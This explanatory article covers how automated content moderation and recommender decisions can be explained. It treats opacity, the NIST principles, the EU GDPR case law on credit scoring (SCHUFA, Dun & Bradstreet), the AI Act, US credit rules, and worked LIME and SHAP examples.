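# Explaining automated decisions: black-box AI in recommendation and content moderation

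## What is a black-box decision system, and what counts as explaining it?

In a black-box decision system, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system turns one into the other, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. Large online platforms use such systems to select or order the items a user sees (recommender systems) and to detect and act on material that breaks the law or the platform's own rules (content moderation systems). Both rely on machine learning, in which engineers use a program to fit decision rules to many past examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to tell people why such a system produced a particular output.

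### One removed post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram, with a title in Portuguese, to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, captioned with short descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples; in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. A machine-learning classifier trained to identify nudity detected and removed the post, according to the case decision in CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law. Facebook (now Meta) restored the post after the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, selected the case. The Board then overturned the original removal because the company's rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness.

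A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. An image reaches it as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and from these it computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the image is to belong to the category "nudity". The score does nothing by itself. In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company describes a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate enforcement system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it less widely) or send it to a human reviewer. That second step commonly compares the score with a threshold. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If s is the score and a and b are two thresholds, with a below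 b, the rule is:

- s below a: leave the post up
- s from a up to b: send it to a reviewer
- s at or above b: remove it

If the thresholds were 0.60 and 0.95, for example, the system would send a photograph that scored 0.80 to a moderator and remove one that scored 0.97 before anyone looked at it.

The question "why did my post disappear?" therefore has two answers. One is what in the picture produced the model's score, and the other is where the company set the threshold for removal. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". That meant raising the threshold, which a company can do without changing the model. A higher threshold leads to fewer wrongful removals but leaves more real violations up. Anyone inside the company with the right access can look up the threshold, but the score is much harder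 to explain.

Some automated moderation is easy to explain. When platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of material they have already identified, the reason for a removal is that the upload matched a fingerprint.

A recommender system uses similar models to choose what to show each user. It typically predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post or video, for instance by clicking, commenting or watching to the end. It then combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. A low-ranked item need not have broken any rule, since its place depends on what else was available to show at that moment. The user may not know that a selection took place. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine-learning engineering, cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62 per cent of the Facebook users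 were unaware that the company curated their feeds. When a friend's story was missing, participants often thought the friend had chosen to exclude them.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why outsiders cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of learned models. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she argued that people have to recognise which form of opacity they face before they can choose a remedy for it.

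Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. A platform has reasons to hide its thresholds from both competitors and spammers. The remedy is to disclose the details, either to everyone or only to an auditor or regulator who must keep them confidential.

Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. Most people cannot read code, so a platform could publish every line of its software without helping most users understand it. They need education, or someone competent to read the code for them.

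Even an expert with full access cannot follow how a learned model reaches its decisions when the model is large and complex. A large image classifier passes pixel values through millions of learned numbers, and no engineer wrote any of them as a rule about nudity or medicine. Disclosing more about the model or training people to understand it does not help much. The remedy has to be technical, either a simpler model or a method that extracts a usable explanation from the complex one.

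Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place. If Facebook had published its nudity classifier in 2020, the classifier would no longer have been secret, but the user in Brazil would still have been unable to read the file, and specialists would still have struggled to say which features of the eight photographs drove the score.

The third source of opacity has grown since Burrell wrote. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes large language models, and any system built on neural networks, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Moderation is moving towards these systems. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun to use large language models for a second opinion on some content before acting. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems that cover the languages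 of 98 per cent of people online; its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. People still make the final decision on some high-impact matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts. A language model can also write a fluent reason for its decision, but that reason is another output of the same opaque system and also needs checking.

Other papers classify opacity differently. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) separates "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and adds a "deep" kind, which concerns what information the data contain once new methods or additional data become available. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds, among others, an adversarial kind, in which the governed system behaves strategically. For feeds and moderation, Burrell's division remains the most useful, because a user, a court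 or an engineer can use it to decide what to ask for.

### What counts as an explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This definition is broad enough to include a coloured map over a photograph, a sentence, a table of weights or a technical report.

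Explanations differ in reach. A local explanation accounts for one output: "the score was high because of these five photographs". A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general: "the classifier responds to uncovered skin and ignores captions". (Both sentences are illustrations, not findings about Instagram.)

They also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow its actual calculation. Suppose a platform screens comments for spam with logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability p:

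z = −3 + 2.0 × (contains a link) + 1.5 × (account less than a day old)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. A comment with a link from a brand-new account gets z = 0.5 and a spam probability of about 0.62. The same comment from an older account gets z = −1 and a probability of about 0.27. The weights are a global explanation, and the sum for one comment is a local one. Both are exact, since the model contains nothing else. Small decision trees, which lead from one yes-or-no question to the next, can be inspected in the same way.

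A post hoc explanation comes from a second method that someone applies to an opaque model after the fact, often by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Phillips and colleagues point out that a logistic regression can be either the model itself or a post hoc explanation of another model. If the formula above is the spam filter, its weights are the true reasons for its decisions. An analyst could also fit the same formula to the outputs of a large neural network, but then the weights only approximate what the network does, and they may look just as tidy when they are wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really did, rather than just sounding right.

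Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that because of this gap, people should stop trying to explain black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds the criticism that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. How far this advice applies to photographs, video and billions of posts is disputed, and depends on how much accuracy is lost by using simpler models.

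Transparency about a system is different from an explanation of one of its decisions. It includes disclosing that a model is in use, what data its builders trained it on, how they tested it and how often it errs. Meta's public account of its enforcement technology, for example, shows that prediction and action are separate steps, but not why the Brazilian post was removed. Even a perfect account of that removal would not show how many similar posts the classifier removes each day. *Algorithmic transparency and accountability of digital services* (Cole, Etteldorf and colleagues, 2023) treats transparency as a precondition both for assessing how algorithmic systems affect individuals and society and for enforcing other rules against the companies that deploy them.

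### Who needs an explanation, and for what

An operator is a person who works with a system's outputs and can accept or overrule them. On a platform, this is usually a moderator with a queue of flagged posts and little time for each. The operator needs to know whether to trust a particular output.

The affected person, whose content or account the decision concerns, wants to know whether there are grounds to contest it. For the Instagram user, it would have been enough to learn which rule the company had applied and that the classifier looked for nudity. The user could then have given the obvious reply that the post was part of a health campaign. *Transparency and Accountability* points out more generally that an explanation can alert people to context the model lacked, which they can raise in an appeal. Several legal duties to explain exist mainly for the affected person's benefit.

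Developers want to know whether the system is broken, and they can use far more technical detail than anyone else. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* records that the Board recommended better automated detection of images with overlaid text, which gave developers a specific problem to work on. A single explanation may help a developer find a fault, but showing that the fault is systematic takes many cases.

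Regulators and the public want to know whether the whole operation is lawful and fair, and explanations of individual decisions are close to useless for that purpose. Kayyali cites Facebook documents, leaked in 2020, according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. Users could not have discovered this from the reasons given for their own removals, however honest and detailed, because it requires error rates broken down by language and type of content.

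### What an operator needs in order to judge credibility

Much of the research on explanation began with the operator in mind. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme was a response to a change in the technology. Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but the learned models that replaced them performed better without producing such a trace.

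In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe 11 teams that developed new models and ways of presenting explanations, and another that worked on the psychology of explanation. One of their motivating examples is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that sifts masses of data. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to pursue. A moderator working through a queue is in much the same position. The programme's questions for an explainable system included "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" DARPA planned to have users perform tasks with and without explanations, and to measure their performance, their satisfaction and whether their trust was appropriate.

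NIST's four principles turn these aims into separate requirements for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Phillips and colleagues accept that not every AI system needs to be explainable.

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process. This principle sets no standard of quality.
- *Meaningful*: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
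- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the process behind it.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. An accurate explanation of a wrong decision is valuable to an operator because it can expose the mistake. If a moderator had received the breast cancer post with the accurate note "uncovered nipples in five of eight photographs", they could have looked at the photographs, read the title and seen that the exception applied. With only a score of 0.97, the moderator would not know what to check. An invented but plausible reason would be worse, because the moderator might believe it and uphold the wrong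 decision.

So an operator first needs grounds to check against the post and the rule. These must also be short enough to use, which brings two of the principles into conflict. A full account of the calculation may be accurate but unreadable, and shortening it leaves things out. Human reviewers' explanations are not a reliable standard for accuracy. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which people gave reasons for selections they had never made.

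The operator also needs a signal when the system can't handle an input reliably. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a classifier for bird species that receives a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or of a bird too blurred to identify with enough confidence. In both cases the system should report the problem and withhold a species name. A threshold on the confidence score can catch the blurred bird but may miss the apple, because a model can return a high score for an input unlike anything in its training data. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating ways for algorithms to detect such limits.

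The Instagram removal was more like the apple example than the blurred bird. The classifier correctly detected nudity in the photographs, and a stricter confidence threshold might not have kept the post up. A nudity detector is not designed to determine whether nudity is part of a health campaign, and it would have been useful to tell a moderator that no part of the system had assessed this.

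## What does the law require to be explained about an automated decision?

Three EU laws bear on this question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights against the "controller", the organisation that decides how their data is used. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk, and most of its duties fall on those who build or use systems in listed sensitive areas. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines. The European Commission enforces it against the largest services, and national authorities deal with the rest (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their posts and to disclose the main parameters of their feeds. But a general right to an explanation of an automated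 decision comes from the GDPR, and the leading cases on it concern credit scores.

### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must be met:

- there is a decision about the person
- it rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone)
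- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment in which no human intervenes.

A controller may still make such a decision, but only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

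Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them and, "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording for the information a controller must provide without being asked.

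For years legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They pointed out that the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) does not include explanation. They also argued that the "logic involved", which Articles 13 and 15 require companies to explain, meant the way a system works in general, because Article 13 requires a company to provide this information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, and Article 15 uses the same words. On this reading, the law would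 require only a global explanation of the system, not a local explanation of a particular decision.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that one could separate a system from its decisions so neatly, since anyone who fully understands a deterministic model and knows its inputs can work out its output. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had a more practical worry that most people lack the time and expertise to use individual explanations. The courts have since resolved the legal dispute, but not this practical problem.

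### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the company what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which items it had used and how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

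Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant challenged the refusal in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough that it could include the result of a calculation. There was no doubt that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

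The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, and the bank would usually not have known how SCHUFA had done so. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which controllers must respect even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

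The SCHUFA ruling matters to platforms that buy scores from outside firms. If a firm estimates the probability that an account is fraudulent, and a platform closes nearly every account above a certain score, the firm could itself be making automated decisions under the ruling's reasoning. It would then owe the account holders an explanation.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

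In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her credit standing insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, finding that this information did not enable her to understand how the agency had forecast her behaviour. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city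 refused because it considered that the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling. She took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information she was owed.

According to the expert, CK needed at least the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, whereas the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court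 referred a long list of questions to the CJEU, which answered them on 27 February 2025.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU started from the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Some language versions use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant" and others one closer to "important", and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is above all to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that the article gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This settled the 2017 argument, because an explanation of the result has to be local.

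The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Even an accurate formula may leave most people unable to see why they were refused. The Court added that the controller must provide an explanation however complex the operations are.

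The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, sums up what the customer should be able to understand: which of her personal data the agency used, and how. It might be appropriate, the Court suggested, to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. The logistic regression for spam described earlier shows how this differs from publishing a formula. A user whose comment scored 0.62 will learn little from the list of weights. It would be more useful to know that the same comment from an older account would have scored 0.27. (A single blocked comment would probably not be serious enough to fall under Article 22.)

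The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. CK had received a figure that was easy to understand but apparently had little to do with the assessment that lost her the contract. With a scoring formula, an expert can expose such a discrepancy by repeating the calculation. This is much harder with a large image classifier, and the judgment does not prescribe a technical method for doing it.

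### How the courts weigh trade secrets

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Under the GDPR's preamble, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but a controller must not refuse all information on that ground.

The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

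A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret, but it can still succeed in keeping information secret. The Court did not say that either secrecy or access generally takes priority. It also preferred short, intelligible explanations, which helps companies because they can often say which data counted against a person without publishing the full formula. A platform might object that even this would help spammers evade its filters. If it bases that objection on trade secrecy, it will have to show the information to a regulator or judge.

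### When a feed or a removal counts as an automated decision

CK had lost a contract, which clearly affected her. It is less clear whether people are affected in the same way when a platform removes their posts or ranks them lower in other people's feeds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, addressed this problem in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026. Such guidelines indicate how regulators read the law, but the courts make the final decision on what it means.

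The EDPB says it "cannot be excluded" that showing particular content to a user through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22, notably where this can have serious consequences for the person. Its earlier draft, from September 2025, gave more detailed reasoning. The draft said that predicting what someone will like from their behaviour is profiling, and that its effects can be significant even if they are economic or social rather than legal. It gave recommender systems for housing or job offers as examples. It drew on older guidance under which an effect is significant if it could change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or lead to their exclusion or discrimination.

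A single ranking in an ordinary feed of friends' posts and videos will rarely meet this test, because whether a video comes third or thirtieth makes no difference to most people's lives. The combined effect of many rankings is harder to judge, for example when a feed shows a teenager thousands of videos about dieting over several months. The EDPB's wording leaves room to treat this as a serious consequence, but it is not obvious which ranking would be "the decision" that the platform had to explain.

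Even where Article 22 does not apply, platforms must give users enough information to make the processing fair, according to the older guidance, which the draft cites. The guidance also describes providing information about the logic of any profiling as good practice. This falls well short of an enforceable right to know why a certain video appeared.

Moderation fits the definition more easily, because the platform takes an identifiable step against a particular person. In the draft, the EDPB said that removing allegedly illegal content could in some cases significantly affect the person who posted it, and that suspending people who misuse a service was likely to affect their rights significantly. Whether the decision is solely automated depends on how the platform arranges its review. In the two-threshold system described earlier, no human is involved in removals above the upper threshold.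 Below it a moderator decides, but under the draft this counts as human involvement only if the moderator's role is meaningful. If the moderator "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation, the decision is still solely automated.

The phrase comes from SCHUFA, where it described a bank's reliance on another company's score. The EDPB's draft applied it to people working with a platform's own tools, which extends the idea considerably. Such reliance is also difficult to measure. If a moderator agrees with the classifier in 95 per cent of cases, the moderator may be approving its suggestions without reading them, or the classifier may be very accurate.

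These passages drew strong objections. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) counted 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations, and listed the use of Article 22 for automated removals, advertising and recommender systems among the main concerns. Meta argued that the draft would require human review on an impossible scale, since large platforms make billions of moderation decisions, and that this would conflict with the DSA's requirement to act quickly against illegal content. It also objected to applying Article 22 to the ordinary operation of a feed. By contrast, European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2025), a network of civil rights organisations, welcomed the draft's emphasis on the error rates of machine-learning moderation tools and the risks they pose when platforms use them at scale.

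The final guidelines partly accommodate the platforms. According to the EDPB's report, they recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and treat the DSA as a law that provides suitable safeguards under Article 22(2)(b). A platform that removes illegal content automatically can therefore rely on a legal authorisation, which answers much of Meta's objection about human review. The DSA still requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so platforms cannot settle complaints by automated means alone.

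Authorisation to automate a decision does not exempt a platform from explaining it, though, because Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions covered by Article 22(1), whichever of the three grounds permits them. How far the authorisation extends is also uncertain. The EDPB made this change in its section on notices about illegal content. The breast cancer post on Instagram was not illegal, and Facebook removed it under its own rules without waiting for a notice. A platform might need to rely on its contract with the user for such removals instead, if they are serious enough to fall under Article 22.

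### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new Article 22 would list the conditions under which controllers may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. The conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The main substantive change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

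The Commission presents this as a clarification. A person could in theory make almost any decision, so if "necessary" is read strictly, a company could hardly ever rely on the contract ground, even for routine decisions. The proposal would give an online lender, for instance, a firmer legal basis for approving and refusing loans automatically. The existing safeguards would remain, including the right to human intervention. A company with several equally effective automated methods would be expected to choose the least intrusive one.

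In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi argues that the proposal replaces a prohibition with a permission, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also argues that a change this important should go through a full legislative process instead of a simplification package.

EDRi's point about the contract clause seems more important than its other one. A rule that allows automated decisions only on three listed grounds still forbids the rest, however it is worded. But if "necessary" no longer means that the company needs to automate, the contract ground will cover many more decisions. This matters for platforms because they have a contract with every registered user.

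The new wording would not by itself abolish the right to an explanation, but a separate amendment to Article 12 could weaken it more. According to EDRi, controllers could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they considered it abusive or if it was not exclusively about data protection. A user who asks why a platform suspended their account usually wants the account back, and the platform could argue that this is a purpose other than data protection.

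None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states' governments had agreed their position on the data protection package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council and the European Parliament still have to adopt a common text, and until they do, the current Article 22 applies.

### The AI Act: explanations for overseers and affected people

The GDPR's explanation duties apply to decisions about people, while the AI Act's apply to systems classed as high-risk. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

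Article 13 requires the companies that develop these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them, called "deployers", to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its technical means of explaining its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Whether people can do all this in practice is an empirical question.

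Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human played a real part, so a rejected job applicant could invoke it even if a recruiter had read the application carefully. It is available only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

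Social media feeds are not on the list. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final compromise with the Council left them out. The Act's preamble indicates that AI models embedded in the largest platforms fall under the DSA's own system for assessing and reducing risks, so platforms have one risk regime to follow instead of two overlapping ones. As a result, users have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of their feeds, and the DSA's risk duties, which concern effects on society, do not entitle individuals to one either.

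Annex III does not list general content moderation either. A platform's system can still be covered if, for example, it targets job advertisements or is intended to influence how people vote.

### The delay and Article 86

The rules on high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready in time, and the EU postponed the rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the revised timelines among the quarter's main developments. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

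The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of developers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the right covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A deployer could therefore argue that no such systems legally exist until December 2027. A claimant could reply that the words "listed in Annex III" are enough to identify them. The deployer's reading seems stronger, because it would be odd to require organisations to explain a system's role more than a year before its developer has to supply the information they need. The Act's transitional rules also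 support this reading. Many systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so some people will have to wait even longer than December 2027. For now, a person refused credit by an algorithm can rely more safely on Article 15 of the GDPR.

### Credit denials and automated decisions in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that turn down an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be more specific than a failure to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards. The model forms include reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

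This duty is narrower than the European one, because it covers only credit and does not entitle applicants to know how the lender processed their data. It is also easier to use, because the lender must give reasons without waiting for a request under data protection law, and nobody has to prove that the decision was solely automated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on that guidance. In November 2025, the bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, chiefly liability for practices that unintentionally disadvantage protected groups.

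California has gone further, with rules that resemble the GDPR. The state's privacy regulator completed them in September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions. These requirements cover decisions on lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment. Businesses must notify people beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic the technology used to process their information and how the business used the output, though it may withhold trade secrets.

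The California rules also define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A moderator who clicked through a queue of flagged posts would probably not qualify. This definition will seldom matter for platforms, however, because California's list of significant decisions includes neither removing a post nor ranking a feed, and the regulator expressly excluded advertising.

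## How is an explanation of an opaque model computed?

EU law can require a platform to explain an automated decision, but the courts have not specified a technical method. Engineers can choose from several, which can give different answers about the same post. For example, suppose a model scores posts using two features: whether the post contains a slur and whether users have reported it. The platform removes any post that scores 0.70 or more.

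| Slur | User reports | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | stays up |
| yes | no | 0.50 | stays up |
| no | yes | 0.20 | stays up |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | removed |

The post that needs explaining has both features, so it scored 0.90 and the platform removed it. The slur alone adds 0.40 to the lowest score, and the reports alone add 0.10. Together they add 0.80, 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. With two features, anyone can read this from the table. A real model may have thousands of inputs, too many to tabulate, so an analyst has to sample its behaviour or look inside it.

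### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". An analyst who uses it does not need the model's code, only the ability to send it inputs and read the scores. There are four steps:

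1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a post or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random.
3. Get the model's score for each copy, and give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

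Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z stands for each altered copy in turn, f(z) is the opaque model's score for it, g(z) is the simple model's score, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues applied by capping the number of words or patches in the explanation.

The example has only four possible copies. If the weight halves with each feature removed, the best-fitting formula is

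score ≈ −0.03 + 0.60 × slur + 0.30 × reports

So LIME would give the slur twice as much influence as the reports. The formula yields 0.87 for the removed post instead of 0.90, because a simple sum cannot represent the extra effect of the slur and the reports together. The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. With equal weights they are 0.55 and 0.25, and if copies close to the original get almost all the weight, they approach 0.70 and 0.40. The analyst chooses the size of the neighbourhood, and nothing in the model determines the right size.

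Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch explains the label, because the tint is everywhere. Second, if the model's behaviour changes abruptly even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it well. The size of the remaining error is a partial sign of this second problem, and they suggested showing it to the user.

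### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a principled way to choose the numbers. Their method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory, named after Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the members and the score is the winnings. To find a feature's share, one adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score rises when this feature arrives, and averages that rise over every possible order of arrival:

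φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of feature i, in this case the slur or the reports.
- F is the set of all features, and |F| is their number, here 2.
- S is a group of features that does not include i. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in the group.
- v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present.
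- S ∪ {i} is the same group with i added, so the last bracket is the amount that i adds to the score.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The whole fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

With two features there are two orders, so the fraction is always ½:

slur = ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55

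reports = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

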